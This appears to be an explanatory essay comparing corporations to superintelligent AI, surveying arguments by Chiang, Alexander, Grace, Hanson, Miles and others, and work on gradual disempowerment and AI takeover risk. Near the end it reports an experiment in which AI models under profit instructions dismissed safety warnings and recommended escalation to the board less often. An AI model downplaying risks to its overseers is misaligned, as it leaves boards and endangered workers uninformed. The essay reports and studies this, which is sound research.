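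In 2021, Alexander attacked an argument of that kind by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a post on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, titled *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he took Acemoglu to be saying that AI can't cause problems in the future because it causes problems now. They share Alexander's concern about AI, but they thought he might have misread Acemoglu. Alexander's readers again argued about whether his analogies were fair. One commenter defended an analogy, saying it accurately reflected the lack of any argument in Acemoglu's article.

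Neither of the two surveys of scepticism about AI risk cites the satire. Yampolskiy's 2021 bibliography has 140 entries, including two other posts by Alexander, but it also omits Chiang's essay. The 2023 survey lists Chiang's essay and Alexander's reply to Acemoglu, but it cites the essay only for the scrambled eggs. Yampolskiy's list of objections has no category for Chiang's claim that technologists are projecting. The nearest entry, which he leaves for future work, is the objection that people who study AI risk are uneducated, crazy or conspiracy theorists, and therefore wrong.

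Yampolskiy also explains his opponents' beliefs by their motives. He suggests that AI researchers have careers and stock options to protect, and he quotes the social scientist Seth Baum, who suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Chiang uses the same method against people who fear superintelligence, and in neither case does it refute the opponents' arguments. Yampolskiy does answer the sceptics' arguments separately, and he admits that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished.

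In a 2021 interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang extended his claim to most anxieties about technology, which he thought were really about how capitalism would use it. This version covers everyone's fears, so Alexander's point that the worry didn't begin in Silicon Valley no longer applies. It still has the same weakness as the original, because people can fear what companies will do with AI and also have good reason to fear AI itself.

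That year Chiang also made the kind of argument Alexander had asked for. In a New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI programs design ever better versions of themselves. He wrote that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives us no reason to think we can build one, and that humans using tools to invent better tools would drive technological progress. This argument is about machines, and readers can assess it without a theory about Musk's unconscious. He later told Time magazine that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is an interesting story idea, but that it is "just jarring" to hear people talk as if it will actually happen. That remark is hard to reconcile with danielsodash's view that Chiang was neutral.

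Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful recent treatment of a related argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument, one of three they reconstruct, is that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In their version, such talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms.

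They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than warnings of extinction do. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They accept that some distraction is possible, since priorities can conflict. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but readers can check the evidence.

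Chiang's own version of the distraction argument is more modest. He rejected the idea of a deliberate ploy and said only that friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulation. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread, judging by Google searches, and that organizations working on it kept their funding. That counts against the idea that worry about extinction simply crowds out concern for present harms, but it can't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about superintelligence.

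## How far corporations resemble superintelligent machines

People who compare corporations to superintelligent AIs draw at least three conclusions. Chiang concluded that corporations are the real danger and that we should worry much less about the machines. Others say we have lived with corporations for centuries and mostly prospered, so we can probably live with superintelligent AI too. Still others think our experience of controlling companies can teach us how to control AI.

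Alexander's satire applies only to the claim that corporations are the real danger. His imaginary critics of black holes and global warming use a resemblance to change the subject, or to explain away what other people believe. Someone who says that we have survived corporations is instead treating companies as evidence about how powerful artificial agents behave, much as Alexander treats stars as a reason to take fusion power seriously. If the existence of companies is some reason to expect single-minded AIs, their record is also some reason to expect those AIs to be bearable.

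### The argument from survival

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gave this argument its strongest form in 2022. She laid out the usual case for AI risk, which is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for us, and so the systems will probably take control of the future from us. She then applied the same argument to corporations. Companies pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, yet hardly anyone thinks they are about to end humanity.

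Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she argues that something must stop companies from destroying the world. Perhaps the people who make up companies rein them in, or companies aren't smart enough or don't act coherently enough. Anyone arguing that AI poses this risk has to mention what stops companies and show that it won't also stop the machines. Alexander applied the same test to Chiang.

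In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson says that large organizations are in effect superintelligences compared with individual people, and that competition between them keeps them tolerable. He expects competition to restrain AI-run ventures too. Some would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the economy. Hanson also counts on legal liability. An AISafety.info answer, *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways*, illustrates this with a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand, and manufacturers gradually learn to build safer robots.

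According to the same answer, this works only if AI systems don't bypass or destroy the legal order. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that even if people can control their organizations, this is weak evidence that they could control something much smarter than any human or organization. A commenter objected that this assumes one AI is already far more capable than the rest, so it can't explain why the AI's owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter answered that developers had no good way to measure dangerous qualities in a model while training it. So a lot depends on how quickly one system could surpass its rivals, and the history of companies is a poor guide to that.

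Arbital is an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment. Its article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* labels the argument from survival the "precedented therefore harmless" fallacy. That label doesn't answer Grace's question about what the relevant differences are, but the article also lists many of them.

### What a company can do that a person can't

Companies are at their most superhuman when they can split a job into many pieces. Arbital gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is far better than anything a single Boeing engineer could design. Companies have less of an advantage in strategy. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players chose their moves together over the internet.

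Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks much faster than people, collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence, which has better thoughts. According to AISafety.info, corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved even that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. Combining many minds also doesn't necessarily produce better thoughts. For example, ten thousand average physicists, however well organized, would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

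Experiments on small groups fit this fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys seven studies, most of which found that groups outperform individuals. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study using a version of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

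Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of why the gains run out. Each person proposes one idea. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120. The group then keeps the best idea. On average, the best idea scores about 111 for two people, 131 for ten, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (Miles gives lower figures in the video: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. Those would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not the 20 he states.)

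Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. If all eight billion people took part, the best idea would score about 228 on average. A single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 230 would do slightly better. This is roughly how quality superintelligence differs from collective superintelligence.

The model assumes that everyone is equally able, that their ideas are independent, and that the group always recognizes the best one. Miles thinks these assumptions make companies look more capable than they are. People in the same firm tend to have the same blind spots, and if half the variance in idea quality were common to the whole group, the best idea from a thousand people would score only about 146. Recognizing a good idea can also be as hard as having it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that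 a commentator took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. Miles doubts that a company playing Go would have chosen that move even if an employee had suggested it.

Other assumptions make the model too harsh on corporations. It ignores that people in a real company improve each other's ideas. A commenter on the AISafety.info article argues that clever enough organization might combine many ordinary minds into something like a greater mind. The model's bell curve also makes extremely good ideas very rare. If a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the typical one, as may be true of inventions, a large group gains much more from having many people look for them than the model suggests.

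Miles's StarCraft example is out of date. He chose the strategy game because people could still beat AI at it, but DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players in January 2019 and by that October ranked above 99.8% of active human players. His point about human teams still holds. Several good players sharing control of one army will lose to a single excellent player, so a company that wanted to win could do no better than hire the best player available, a limit that AI developers no longer face.

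Companies also can't react faster than the people in them, and they usually react more slowly, even though they can do an enormous amount of work in a week. Miles compares them to sending a disk through the post, which delivers a lot of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks these slow reactions are a large part of why governments can control companies at all. Software could have both high output and quick reactions.

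The last difference in ability is self-improvement. A company can train its staff and rearrange its departments, but it can't redesign its employees' brains. Arbital remarks that few companies even try cheap improvements such as internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. An AI might be able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. It's uncertain how much it would improve this way, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

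### What holds a company back

Grace's question concerns goals as well as ability, because a slow and fairly stupid organization could still do terrible harm if everyone in it worked towards a harmful goal, though usually they don't. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but says their staff might still balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. Managers also have their own interests. An executive who had the head of a rival company murdered would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to other people. A paperclip maximizer would have no such divided loyalties, and Arbital expects copies of it to cooperate perfectly. This is questionable, since copies working on different tasks could come to pursue different goals.

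Companies also face outside restraints from rivals of their own size, governments, customers and suppliers, all of whom think as fast as the companies' managers. The competition Hanson describes restrains companies well when no competitor is much stronger than the others. The concern raised on Arbital is an AI that gets so far ahead that it can ignore everyone else.

People also look to these restraints for lessons about controlling AI. AI Impacts treats institutions as past attempts to control intelligences that outperform individuals, and asks whether any of the methods keep working as the group gets smarter. It also warns that some won't transfer, since a fence, for example, won't contain software. A commenter there argued that corporations aren't superintelligences, because outsiders can often spot a better strategy than the firm's own. The reply was that even if they aren't, corporations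 can still provide examples of people trying to constrain powerful agents in advance.

Some legal scholars have proposed treating AIs a little like companies. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. He thinks this would reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with treating them purely as property. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to law and also to use contracts and courts to compete and cooperate. An AI that gains from trade and needs courts to enforce its contracts has a reason to keep the peace. But this doesn't protect against an AI that can take what it wants without trading. The threat of jail, which works on a company's directors, also has no obvious equivalent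 for software.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable. If he is right, the people in a company may be its most useful feature because they provide that feedback.

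### When the company runs on AI

Miles sets aside companies' own use of AI because it makes the comparison circular. But using AI also threatens the restraints that make companies tolerable, and Alexander had worked through this possibility before he wrote the satire.

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Alexander then has the company replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies,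 and the business no longer serves any purpose except growth.

A smaller version needs only two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If they trade only with each other, they could keep expanding without any human wanting either product.

Alexander doubts that this would happen on purpose. The earliest companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and all of them ultimately have human investors. He thinks people could drop out only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies each served the next one slightly wrong. To use an invented figure, if each layer kept 99% of what the previous one wanted, about 37% of the original aim would remain after a hundred layers. He mentions a real but small accident of this sort, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics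 cost more than $20 million.

Alexander also thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before such an economy formed. But he writes that if automated companies did take over, the political problem of regulating corporations would become the scientific problem of making AI friendly. This view is much closer to Chiang's comparison than the satire suggests. In 2016, Alexander was willing to treat companies as possible superintelligences, as long as the comparison was a reason to worry about AI.

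Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite Alexander's post in *Gradual Disempowerment* and develop the idea into a general theory. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work, which matters even when nobody is trying to steer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

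If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes have no effect when nobody needs the workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying. None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone. The result might be prosperity in which people have little say or, at worst, an economy that outbids them for land and energy.

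This is probably the best reply to the argument from survival. On this view, companies have been bearable because they needed us, so their good record is little evidence of how companies that don't need us would behave. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe one way that need could shrink. Some of an employee's influence comes from knowing things nobody has written down, and AI can turn such knowledge into something the firm owns.

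Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories like this leave out conflict. He says that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse, and that it is implausible for a society to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect competition and lobbying to weaken it. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when workers and voters still have plenty of leverage and might use it because they can see what is coming. It is weaker once AI has replaced most of them.

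In September 2026, an experiment reported in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested a small part of this process. It gave eight AI models the role of financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. Each model read a company document that contained an ambiguous warning, such as workplace accidents doubling two quarters in a row, and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. The model then had to assess how serious the problem was and whether to tell the board. Some prompts included a short paragraph that made maximizing profit the primary objective but also warned against missing real risks. A second version spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake, and a control version left the paragraph out. Three documents, three versions, eight models and fifty repetitions produced 3,600 trials. A panel of three models scored them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash,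 which was also one of the eight models tested.

The short profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. It had a larger effect on recommendations to escalate to the board, which fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The version that spelled out the costs had smaller effects, 5.4 points on dismissals and 8.4 on escalation. The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases, but as with Facebook in Alexander's example, recognizing the risk did not ensure that they acted on it.

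Under the profit instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 21 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, making o4-mini reason for longer cut that increase to about 3 points, so the problem looks fixable, at least in this form. None of the eight models, all from 2025, ignored clear emergencies.

It is less certain that profit was the cause. So ran a further test without the warnings about over- and under-reporting. A profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points and a safety objective by only 0.6, but "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2 and "reasonable diligence" by 6.1, though the last increase could be chance. Perhaps almost any businesslike instruction raises dismissals in these models unless it is about safety. The experiment also didn't compare the models with human managers, who might bury more warnings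 than the models did if told to maximize profit. A company that replaces its managers with AI may therefore not bury more warnings, but it does lose the chance that a manager will refuse to go along.

### Whether AI is an agent at all

These arguments treat both companies and AIs as things that pursue goals. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think this is a mistake. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi describes language models as recent, minor members of an older family of "monsters" that includes the market, the corporation and the state. Unlike Kuipers and Stross, who likened companies to intelligent machines, Shalizi likens the machines to institutions, which he doesn't think have minds.

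On this view, they are alike in compressing information. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that a price sums up a vast amount about who makes and wants a product, so buyers don't need to know the details. Government statistics similarly summarize a population, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. Each summary leaves things out, and the omissions can hurt people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi, gives the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad until it just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense.

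Farrell and Shalizi therefore call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They say the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They would rather study who gains and loses when a bureaucracy starts to rely on AI summaries. Junior officials, for example, might learn to write reports that produce summaries favourable to them.

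Calling a model a summary describes what it learns from text well, but describes what developers then build with it less well. Companies now use language models to run agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the description doesn't tell us what these agents will do. The 2025 article accepts that an artificial system could in principle have the capacities of an intelligent agent, and denies only that large models are such systems.

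Something without a mind can still do harm. Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, destroyed older ways of life and often operated without regard for the people inside them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar danger, which would exist even if AI were only another social technology, provided it was the first that could run without humans.
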